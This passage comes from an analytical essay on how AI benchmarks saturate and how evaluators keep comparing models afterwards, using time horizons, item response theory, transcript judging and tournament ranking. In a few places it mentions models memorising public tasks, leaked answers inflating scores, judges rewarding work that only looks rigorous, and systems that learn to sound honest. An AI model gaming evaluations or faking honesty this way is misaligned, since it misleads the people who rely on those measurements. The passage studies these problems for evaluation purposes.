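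Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15. By March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. So the measure was still useful for correcting a forecast, even though it could no longer rank the top models.

Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

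Two outside analyses test the time horizon as a unit of measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the claim that equal proportional increases in the horizon reflect equal gains in capability, at least for the short tasks that separated older models.

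The other analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), concerns the human times. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the models about equally cancels out of a trend. The error would not cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. On this evidence, the trend deserves more trust than any single model's horizon.

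METR published its next version in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR's own researchers had to score some of the open-ended work, so the new version relies less on automatic grading.

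The dates matter to the optimists' argument. METR noticed the failure almost immediately but took about nine months to publish a replacement, and several generations of models came out in that time.

The expense helps to explain the delay. If METR wanted two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work. At $300 an hour, that comes to $960,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Each attempt would also take most of a working week.

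One way around this is to stop timing people and measure how much a model helps them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A task like this has no fixed top score, so it should saturate later than a pass-or-fail test. But it is only one task, and there is a limit to how fast the program can run. The result is also relative to Opus 4.6, so METR would have to keep testing older models alongside new ones to maintain a continuous record.

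### Benchmarks as instruments that wear out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this cycle with an economic model in which benchmarks depreciate like machinery. A system's score s is its true quality q, plus a bias ξ from sources such as leaked questions, plus random noise ε, which they divide by the benchmark's validity B:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

If the benchmark loses half its validity, the standard deviation of the noise doubles. Validity is the sum of what each question contributes:

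B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here ω is the question's weight, θ is its difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z is the question's exposure, meaning how well developers or models can predict it. The function φ peaks at zero, so a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the best models' capability. It contributes little if every strong model gets it right or none does.

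Suppose a test has four equally weighted questions with difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4, none of which has leaked, and let φ(x) be exp(−x²). When capability is 3, validity is about 1.75. When capability reaches 5, validity falls to about 0.39 and the variance of the noise is about twenty times as large. The hardest question now accounts for 95% of the validity, so if it leaks, the test has almost no validity left.

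In practice, scores on a worn-out test bunch together just below 100%. The equation for the score leaves this out and implies that they scatter widely. The noise appears only when someone tries to convert the scores into an estimate of capability, as METR does. A model that passes nearly every task could have a time horizon of 6 hours or 60 hours.

Esposito and Zhang argue that replacement gets more expensive at an increasing rate as models improve. A useful new question must have a difficulty close to c, the capability of the best models, so if writing a question of difficulty θ costs C(θ), each replacement costs about C(c). They assume that C curves upwards because few experts can write questions that a leading model can't answer, and hiring many ordinary annotators does not make up for the shortage.

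This is an assumption about cost that the model doesn't prove. The supporting evidence is data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium they earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that difficult work costs more, but the difference is modest, and a snapshot of wages can't show how the cost changes as models improve.

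METR's tasks are better evidence. The cost of timing a person is roughly proportional to the length of the task, so with the number of tasks fixed, it doubles whenever the horizon doubles. Three doublings at the long-run rate take about 20 months and multiply the cost by eight. The increase is convex if capability means the logarithm of the horizon, because cost then rises exponentially with capability, but it is linear if capability means the horizon in hours. Either way, the cost grows quickly over time unless METR finds a cheaper method.

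Some fields have cheaper methods. An evaluator can pose an unsolved mathematical problem without being able to solve it, and a proof checker can grade the answer. The evaluator then needs no expert at the level of the model, and a question's difficulty no longer depends on its author's skill, as Esposito and Zhang assume it does. But each problem works only once, because later models may have seen the solution after someone publishes it, and a handful of famous problems makes a poor scale.

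The last part of their argument is that a benchmark's maker stops investing in it earlier than would be best for society. A good benchmark also helps regulators, customers and rival developers, so its maker captures only a share α of its value. If that value grows with the square root of the money spent, a maker who captures a quarter of it will spend only a sixteenth of the ideal amount.

This gives a reason for public funding, but it may overstate the shortage. AI developers pay for private tests to find out whether a new model is better than the last one, so the shortage is more likely to affect tests that outsiders can use. Esposito and Zhang also note that companies have an incentive to influence which questions a public benchmark includes. A company could raise its score without falsifying it by getting the skills its models lack left out of the test.

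They recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing how the test works, who wrote it and whether it has saturated. In their model, a benchmark's validity in each period is what remains from the previous period plus what new questions add. If the rate of loss doubles, the benchmark's owner must add twice as much to maintain the same validity, or it will eventually fall by half.

In this account, developers who optimise for a test only damage it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) starts from the more hopeful premise that benchmarks lead developers to invest in real capabilities, and asks how much weight each question should have to direct that investment well. Its answer is

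v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

where w is the value of improving on each question, M describes how readily developers can improve, Σ is the noise in the scores and r sets how much the noise matters. If the questions don't interact, the weight for each one is w × m/(m + rσ²). Take two questions of equal value, with w and rσ² both at 1. If m is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

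A question that is very hard to make progress on therefore gets little weight, even if it is the only one that still separates the best models. Esposito and Zhang would value that question most. Ranking current models and guiding future development require different questions, so a developer who uses one benchmark for both has to compromise.

### When harder examples stop helping

Evaluators can keep extending an existing test with examples that current models get wrong, instead of building a new one from nothing. Researchers call this a dynamic benchmark. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out how much it can achieve.

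In this model, developers train a classifier that misclassifies at most a share ε of the current data. Annotators then search the full range of examples that matter for cases the classifier gets wrong. The organisers mix these failures with the earlier data, developers train a new classifier, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a majority vote of all the classifiers decides each case. The model is generous because it assumes that annotators find every kind of failure.

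Three rounds are enough to reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε² if the initial data match the full range of examples. Half the second classifier's data consists of examples the first one got wrong. If each classifier has an error of ε on its own data, the second fails on at most a fraction 2ε of those examples, so both are wrong together on at most 2ε² of all cases. The majority vote is wrong only when at least two of the three classifiers are, and adding the overlaps with the third gives a total of at most 6ε². If ε is 5%, the vote is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

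After that, more rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are cases in which the error stays at or above ε²/8. This happens because each set of failures becomes a smaller part of the whole as organisers add more sets. With 20 equally weighted sets and an ε of 5%, a new classifier could get one entire set wrong and still meet its target.

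This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often it happens. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process 100 times on a set of photographs and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs. The error levelled off above zero in both, although a perfect classifier existed. They also found that a more elaborate design, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, can reduce the error to the order of ε³. They had hoped for ε⁴ from those nine rounds.

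Wrong labels make things worse. If the share of examples with random labels exceeds ε, no classifier can learn them, so they keep appearing among the failures and, within a limited number of rounds, make up a substantial part of the data.

The theory is about training on the benchmark, so its three-round limit doesn't carry over to tests that developers keep out of training, but wrong labels are a problem for those tests too. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model gets 98% of the others right. It will miss about 20 sound questions along with most or all of the faulty ones. A harder test made from the missed questions would be about half faulty, compared with 2% of the original. This may be why so many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 kept failing turned out to be faulty. Builders of harder tests therefore also have to put more work into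 checking the questions as models improve.

### Tests meant to rule out danger

Leading developers also use tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Their safety policies name dangerous capabilities, and a developer tries to show that a new model lacks them. A low score is reassuring if the developer has tried hard to elicit the capability. A saturated test doesn't help, because it puts no upper limit on what the model can do.

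Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One threshold in its policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Earlier models had fallen short on Anthropic's research tests, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of them, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model met the threshold. They said no, and Anthropic concluded the same.

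The survey has some advantages over the tests. The researchers knew the job, and no developer could have trained the model on their answers. But 16 colleagues who see the same evidence can all make the same mistake. They also work for the company whose product they are judging, and a yes could have meant costly new safeguards for it. Their answers can't be compared with any earlier scale, so a reader can't tell how close the model came.

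By November, METR, an outside group, had estimated that Anthropic's AI research was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. As a result, they moved their forecasts earlier, and all of them now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

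An outside estimate removes some of the conflict of interest, and a measure of research pace has no maximum score. But the estimate is very uncertain: METR would not have been surprised by any speedup factor from 1.3 to 3. METR also published its study with heavy redactions, so outsiders can't check much of it. An estimate of how much AI has already sped up research also comes too late to warn anyone before the model is in use. A hard enough benchmark can give that warning.

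When a model reaches the top of a test for a dangerous capability, the developer has to work out whether the test was too easy or the model has become dangerous. Building harder tests until the model scores low on one would not settle this. If the model has the capability, a better test will show it, and no replacement can honestly restore the reassurance that earlier low scores gave.

### The proxy treadmill

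Researchers in other fields have described similar cycles. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compare failures of proxy measures in neuroscience, economics and ecology. They treat Goodhart's law as one of several names for the same mechanism, and note that the failure is often partial. One result is a cycle they call the proxy treadmill, in which a regulator replaces a measure that agents have learned to game, the agents learn to game the new one, and the regulator has to replace it again.

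SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fit this description fairly well, since leaked answers helped to spoil both, often without anyone setting out to cheat.

Other replacements were needed because models had improved. METR keeps part of its suite private and looks for cheating, but the suite still ran out of tasks that models failed. It would have needed longer tasks even if every developer had behaved perfectly. Esposito and Zhang also write of a "benchmark treadmill", but their use of the term includes tests that real progress has made too easy. The metaphor fits these cases poorly, because someone on a treadmill stays in the same place and these replacements followed real gains in capability.

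Secret questions and fresh copies help when scores rise because of gaming, but only harder tasks help when they rise because of progress. AI testing also lacks the independent regulator that John and colleagues describe. Developers train the models, choose many of the tests and decide which scores to publish. A state education department that sees inflated scores can change the exam for every school, but no one has similar authority over AI benchmarks. A developer that does well on a failing test can keep reporting its scores as long as customers take notice of them.

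## Comparing models after their scores have converged

A harder test can take months to build, and in the meantime developers release new models that all score near the top of the old test. Until the harder test is ready, evaluators can combine the results of many tests into a common scale, so that a model's place doesn't depend on any single test. They can also compare how each model solved the questions that every strong model now gets right.

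### A common scale for models and tests

Item response theory, a standard statistical tool for comparing students who sat different exams, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that these estimates stay on one scale even when different models answer different questions, unlike simple pass rates.

The formula follows from one assumption about odds. Let C be a model's capability, D the difficulty of a test and s the share of the test that the model gets right, so that its odds of success are s/(1 − s). Suppose the odds are even when C equals D, and each extra unit of capability multiplies them by the same factor, e^α. Then

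s/(1 − s) = e^(α(C − D))

and solving for s gives

s = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))) = σ(α(C − D))

where σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a practical reason for using the logistic function. They expect a score to rise roughly in line with capability unless the test is much too easy or much too hard, and the logistic function is a smooth curve with that shape.

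The slope α depends on how varied the questions are. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test of 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty is very sensitive to capability near that difficulty and useless elsewhere, while a test whose questions vary a lot in difficulty covers a wide range but has few questions at each level. To raise its score from 10% to 90%, a model needs to gain 2.2 units of capability when α is 2 and 8.8 units when α is 0.5.

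A test is saturated when models' scores reach the flat top of the curve. With α at 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. For a model that starts five units above the difficulty, the same gain raises the score from 99.3% to 99.8%. For the gap between the two scores to be twice its standard error, the test needs about 34 questions in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. Even with that many questions, a few errors in the answer key would hide the smaller difference.

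### How overlapping tests link models

Suppose test A has a difficulty of 0, test B is much harder, and both have a slope of 1. An old model, X, has a score only on test A, and a new model, Z, has a score only on test B. A third model, Y, has scores on both.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 5 |

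Y's 88% on A puts its capability at 2. Its 12% on B means it is two units below B's difficulty, which must therefore be 4. Z's 73% on B then puts Z at 5, four units above X, although X and Z have no test in common. Giving both of them test A wouldn't have helped much, because Z would have scored 99.3%, and a model at 6 would have scored almost the same.

In practice B's slope is unknown too, so the evaluator needs at least two models that took both tests. Errors in these linking models' scores also affect the estimates for other models. If Y's score on B should have been 8% instead of 12%, B's difficulty would be about 4.4, and every model the evaluator had placed by its score on B would move up by 0.4.

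Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three or fewer results. A program then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted the scores. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every C and D, or double every C and D and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

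The single number summarizes benchmark results fairly well, accounting for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On the original scale, the best models' scores rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as effort levels, so a model that evaluators run in more settings has more chances of a lucky result. It is also hard to estimate how difficult the newest tests are, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is as flat as it is at the top. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

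### Order and distance

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In 2026 critics objected that the size of these intervals comes from the assumed curve, not from anything the tests measure.

The estimated distance between two models depends on the curve used to convert their scores. Item response theory commonly uses the logistic curve or the cumulative normal curve, which are both S-shaped. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and going from 99.3% to 99.8% are both gains of one unit. On the normal curve, the second gain is only about 55% as large as the first. The two curves agree much better in the middle of the range, where the normal curve makes the gain from 73% to 88% only 9% smaller than the gain from 50% to 73%. Distances are therefore least certain when they are based on scores near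 the top or bottom of a test.

The objection also has a more general form. One can relabel every capability C as g(C), where g is any function that preserves order. If each benchmark's curve may take any rising shape, adjusting the curves to match leaves the predicted scores exactly the same. For example, a gain of 0.55 units a year is a straight line on the index, but if one relabels C as e^C, the yearly gain itself grows by 73% a year. METR's time horizon is close to a relabelling of this kind, so the same models can follow a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other. Only the assumption that all benchmarks have the same logistic shape, apart from position and slope, rules out such relabellings, and nobody has a strong reason to think it is true.

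The critics also object that people design tests around current models. A new benchmark attracts attention if current models get clearly different scores on it, so its builders tend to choose tasks at which those models are starting to succeed. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If tests shift towards what the newest models do best, the index will show faster progress in general capability, but part of that speed-up will come from the change in tests.

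Estimating each test's slope only partly corrects for this. The fitting procedure includes a small penalty that pulls slopes down. Suppose a new test has a true slope of 2 but the fit estimates it at 1.5. A rise from 27% to 73% on that test is a gain of one unit, but the index would record 1.33.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. The change could be real, but it came within months of the first reasoning models and the wave of new tests. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

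The order of the models is more reliable, because no relabelling can change it. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites supporting work by Ndzomga on agent benchmarks, in which the models' ranking held up better than their absolute scores when the software around them changed.

When two models have similar scores on the index, the mix of tests can decide which one ranks higher. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In late 2025, the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another. The index gives good evidence that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but it can't show that progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was faster than progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

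The question of distance came up in April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview. To see whether its progress was speeding up, Anthropic had built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, many of them private. It found that its recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on which earlier model it chose as the turning point. It said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position on the scale had wide error bars.

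*Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong article, concludes from the index that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. This estimate depends on distances in the part of the scale with the fewest tests. The claim that Mythos Preview was more capable than Anthropic's earlier models relies much less on the index. A common scale keeps old results useful, but someone still has to build tests that the newest models fail.

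### Reading how a model solved a question

Two models can reach the same right answer in different ways. One may go straight to it, while the other tries four approaches and gets there by luck. A transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, shows this difference even when the models' scores have converged.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests whether evaluators can estimate capability from such transcripts. The researchers recreated saturation from past data, so that they could check each estimate against results on harder questions:

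1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. The models from one half-year served as references, whose capability was known, and those from the next were the targets.
2. They called a question saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. All other questions were unsaturated.
3. They gave each estimation method transcripts from up to 100 saturated questions, and only those in which the model had answered correctly.
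4. They compared the estimates with the targets' capability on the unsaturated questions, which they measured with item response theory.

The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, and covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It compared four methods. The first used countable features of the text, such as its length, the number of tool calls and how often the model hedged. The second used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. In the third, absolute scoring, an AI judge rated one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. In the fourth, pairwise judging, an AI judge read two correct transcripts for the same question and picked the one it thought came from the more capable model.

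Pairwise judging needs an extra step to turn preferences into capabilities. The researchers first had the judge compare reference models with each other, to measure how strongly its preferences responded to known differences in capability. The method assumes that the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers one model to another is this sensitivity, k, times the difference in their capabilities. For example, suppose k is 0.8 and the judge prefers a target model to a reference model of capability 1 in 80 of 100 comparisons. The study's formula adds one to the wins and one to the losses, so the log odds are ln(81/21), or 1.35. Dividing by 0.8 puts the target about 1.7 units above the reference, at 2.7. The method then averages these estimates over all references and benchmarks, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Because it also relies on the logistic assumption, the criticism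 about distance applies here too.

Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, or a typical miss of about half a unit. The baseline, which gave every target the average capability of the references, had a mean squared error of 1.37, or a typical miss of about 1.2 units. The study reports this difference as a 5.3-fold improvement. The other methods had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none did significantly better than the baseline on the study's main statistical test, which also penalises unstable predictions.

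The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecaster could instead add the previous half-year's average gain to the references' average. With the overall capability estimates that the study lists, this rule gives errors for the early-2026 models of about 0.06 in science and 0.15 in coding, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 for pairwise judging. The comparison is rough because the study scored its predictions against capability on the unsaturated questions only. But it suggests that much of the fivefold improvement comes from recognising that the new models are better on average, which a trend line would also have predicted. Pairwise judging has the advantage of not relying on the trend to continue.

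The error fell most in coding, from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were smaller and not statistically significant. Coding and cybersecurity tasks involve many steps, so two successful attempts can differ a lot, while a correct answer to a science question may take a few lines. The "true" capabilities in coding and cybersecurity were also based on the least data, with only 23 models on the study's main list. *Model or Scaffold?* cites a warning from Jiang and colleagues that estimates of question difficulty are already poor with 30 models.

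The researchers then removed parts of the transcripts to see what the judge relied on. Without the models' written reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The rise in mathematics, from 0.31 to 0.51, could have been due to chance. Removing tool calls and their results raised the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference in coding, although they take up about half of the transcript in both fields. Removing the models' ordinary messages had no significant effect in any field.

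Many developers hide their models' reasoning, which could have made the method useless for the models that matter most. The study therefore tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding with every model's reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. That is encouraging, but the test covered only coding, where the method works best.

### Where transcript judging fails

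The researchers repeated the experiment on older models in science and mathematics. The table gives the mean squared error for each group of targets.

| Targets released | Science, baseline | Science, pairwise | Maths, baseline | Maths, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
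| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of the ten cases. Two of these were ties, probably because the method discards a benchmark if the judge can't tell stronger references from weaker ones, and uses the references' average when no benchmarks are left. An evaluator would at least know when this had happened. In the other two cases, mathematics in early 2025 and early 2026, the method's estimates were worse than the average, and the evaluator would have had no warning.

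The early-2025 failure coincided with the first reasoning models in the study. The error in mathematics was 0.24 for the three targets that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were, which the judge placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The researchers suspected that the long reasoning text had made the judge less accurate, but removing it reduced the error only to 3.37, a drop that was not statistically significant. The method based on countable features did far worse, with an error of 578, after learning from models that wrote much shorter answers.

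Underestimating a model is worse for safety than overestimating it, and an evaluator who relied on transcripts in early 2025 would have badly underestimated a new kind of model just as its mathematical ability jumped. However, the study found that the error of pairwise judging doesn't grow as targets become more capable than the references, so a large gain in capability alone may not make the method fail. A change in how models work seems to be a greater risk to the method.

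The error also grows with the time between the reference models and the models being estimated. For early-2026 models in science, it was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. The error grew in much the same way when the researchers used newer references to estimate older models.

Another problem is that weaker references and some targets still got some of the study's saturated questions wrong, even though three strong references had answered them. When the researchers kept only questions that all 16 references and targets in a period had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. The best result was in coding, where the error was 19% of the baseline's, but in science it was 18% above the baseline's. A benchmark on which every current model scores 100% is closer to this stricter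 set, so an evaluator should expect pairwise judging to cut the error by about half there, and perhaps not at all in science.

One example suggests why science questions are difficult to judge. The question asks for the possible energies of a simple quantum system. A weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, recalled the standard result and answered in a few lines, while a stronger one, GLM-5.2, wrote out a derivation. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer whichever came first, because it showed more work, and praised its rigour. It didn't notice that the derivation gives the sum of two squares as 1 when the sum is 2.

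That cue works only as long as nobody optimises for it. If developers trained models to write longer derivations, the judge could favour those models more often without any gain in their capability, which would be another case of decoupling. Using more questions wouldn't fix this bias. In at least one case, pairwise judging in mathematics became less accurate as the judge saw more questions, presumably because it kept making the same kind of mistake.

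### Ranking by knockout tournament

Pairwise judging is also expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. In the October study, judging one half-year's models in pairs cost $55 to $105, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a cheaper method. An AI judge sorts the models' answers to a question into rough tiers, then compares them in a knockout tournament. After each round, the judge adds more specific criteria to its checklist, so that it can make finer distinctions in the later, closer matches. For a coding question about whole numbers, for example, it added a check on whether the program rejects 3.0.

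Chen and colleagues tested SEAL on four saturated benchmarks, with eight strong models on each. SEAL needed about 12 calls to the judge per question, while comparing every pair would take 28. Its rankings correlated with those from the full set of comparisons at 0.83 to 1.00, and it chose the same winner every time. The refined checklist seems to help, since the same tournament with a fixed checklist had correlations of 0.57 to 0.93.

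These figures show that SEAL is a good shortcut to the ranking its judge would produce from a full comparison, but not that this ranking is right. The same model, GPT-5.5, judged both the tournament and the full comparison, so any bias it has would appear in both. The October study checked its rankings against harder questions, but Chen and colleagues did not. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren, the full comparison had a correlation of −0.57 with the models' actual scores. The scores were so close that their order may have been mostly noise, but the judge may also have rewarded clear explanations more than mathematical skill. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

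SEAL also produces only a ranking. It shows which of eight models the judge prefers, but not how far ahead the winner is or whether the whole group has improved since last year. To find that out, an evaluator would have to include older models of known capability and calibrate the judge on them.

### Dependence on earlier models

The common scale needs models that took both old and new tests, and pairwise judging needs reference models whose capability someone has already measured. In the October study, removing the strongest reference models worsened the estimates much more than removing the weakest.

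Both methods also assume that new models resemble old ones. The common scale assumes that a model's gains on different tests go together roughly as they did for its predecessors, and the transcript method assumes that the signs of a capable model stay the same. Reasoning models fit these assumptions less well, which is why the apparent acceleration of 2024 is hard to interpret on the index and why the judge's estimates for early 2025 were so far off. When a new kind of model arrives, agreement between the two methods would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, because both could be wrong at once.

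The October study could correct its references after every half-year because it had the harder questions. An evaluator with only a saturated test would have to use this year's estimates as next year's references. If an evaluator had done this in mathematics in early 2025, they would have added the reasoning models to the reference group with estimates two to three units too low, and would probably have underestimated the models of late 2025 as well.

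## When a change in performance remains visible

An evaluator can correct a wrong estimate only if something later reveals the mistake, as the harder questions did for transcript judging. Some kinds of work supply corrections like this every day, and others almost never do. Performance is observable when a real change in it produces a change that evaluators can detect. Five conditions make that likely:

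1. Something outside the system settles the result.
2. The score is hard to raise without the capability.
3. There is room above the current best.
4. Results arrive soon, and failures are affordable.
5. The grader can tell better work from worse.

Ground truth is a result that doesn't depend on the system under test or on a grader's opinion. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test of office work that comes close to this. In each task, an AI agent receives a request to carry out in a small simulated company with customer records, inboxes and spreadsheets. The score depends only on the data the agent leaves behind, so the agent can't raise it by saying in its reply that it has finished.

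A score should also be hard to raise without getting better at the work. GDPval is a public set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has a private, extended version. Of the five models Mercor lists, Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks (78.6%) and the highest on the private version (65.3%). Its score drops by 13 points, while the other four models' scores drop by 23 to 27. The uneven drops suggest that some models had learned the public tasks, though Mercor's tasks may also happen to suit Fable 5.

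A test can't register an improvement once models have reached its maximum score. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems with known answers, so a better model could gain two points at most. Scores on the Remote Labor Index can rise much further. Its human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later figures of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better supporting software, which accounts for an unknown part of the rise.

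The last two conditions can partly make up for each other. Suppose an evaluator compares two systems n times, and the better one comes out ahead with probability q. Chance alone would give one half, and the standard error of the share of wins is about 1/(2√n). For the lead to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs

n = 1/(q − ½)²

About six comparisons are enough if q is 0.9, but the evaluator needs 100 if q is 0.6 and 400 if q is 0.55. Careless grading and luck in the outcome both lower q. Four hundred one-minute comparisons take a day, but if each takes a year, the evaluator has to run hundreds at the same time. If a biased grader pushes q below 0.5, extra comparisons only make the evaluator more confident of the wrong answer.

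### Four kinds of work

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of work that people might want from an AI system.

| Condition | Machine-checked proof | Merged code change | Year-long business decision | Honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside result | Yes, the proof checker | Partly: tests and users, but a person decides whether to merge | Yes, profit or loss | Rarely, since outcomes show accuracy and not honesty |
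| Hard to raise without the capability | Yes, if experts check the formal statement | Partly: models can memorise fixes or satisfy weak tests | Partly: luck and accounting choices also raise profit | No: a system can learn what sounds honest |
| Room above the current best | Yes, many problems remain open | Yes for large changes, little on old benchmarks | Yes | Probably, but no scale shows how much |
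| Soon and affordable | Yes, a failed attempt costs only computing | Mostly, though some bugs surface months later | No | Sometimes, but not when the stakes are high |
| Grader can tell better from worse | Only valid from invalid | Fairly well, with some inconsistency | Poorly, from a single outcome | Poorly: people often prefer agreeable advice |

Merged code shows changes in performance reasonably well. Its main weakness is that a merge depends on a person's judgement, which can be inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some human patches that their own projects had once accepted. A slower check is whether users later report bugs and whether other programmers can build on the code.

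The outcome of a business decision is excellent ground truth, but it arrives too late. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a developer might accept a less direct measure in exchange for safety. The developer could train a system to increase the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company by any legal means. Each step brings the measure closer to what the developer wants, but increases the financial and legal risk. The pretend account gives fast, cheap results, but it leaves out much of what makes running a company hard.

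Honest advice fails for a different reason. Advice is honest if the adviser believes it, but events can only show whether it was correct. An honest adviser is sometimes wrong, and a dishonest one gives correct advice when the truth suits them. A record of accurate advice is therefore good evidence of knowledge but much weaker evidence of honesty.

### Machine-checked mathematics

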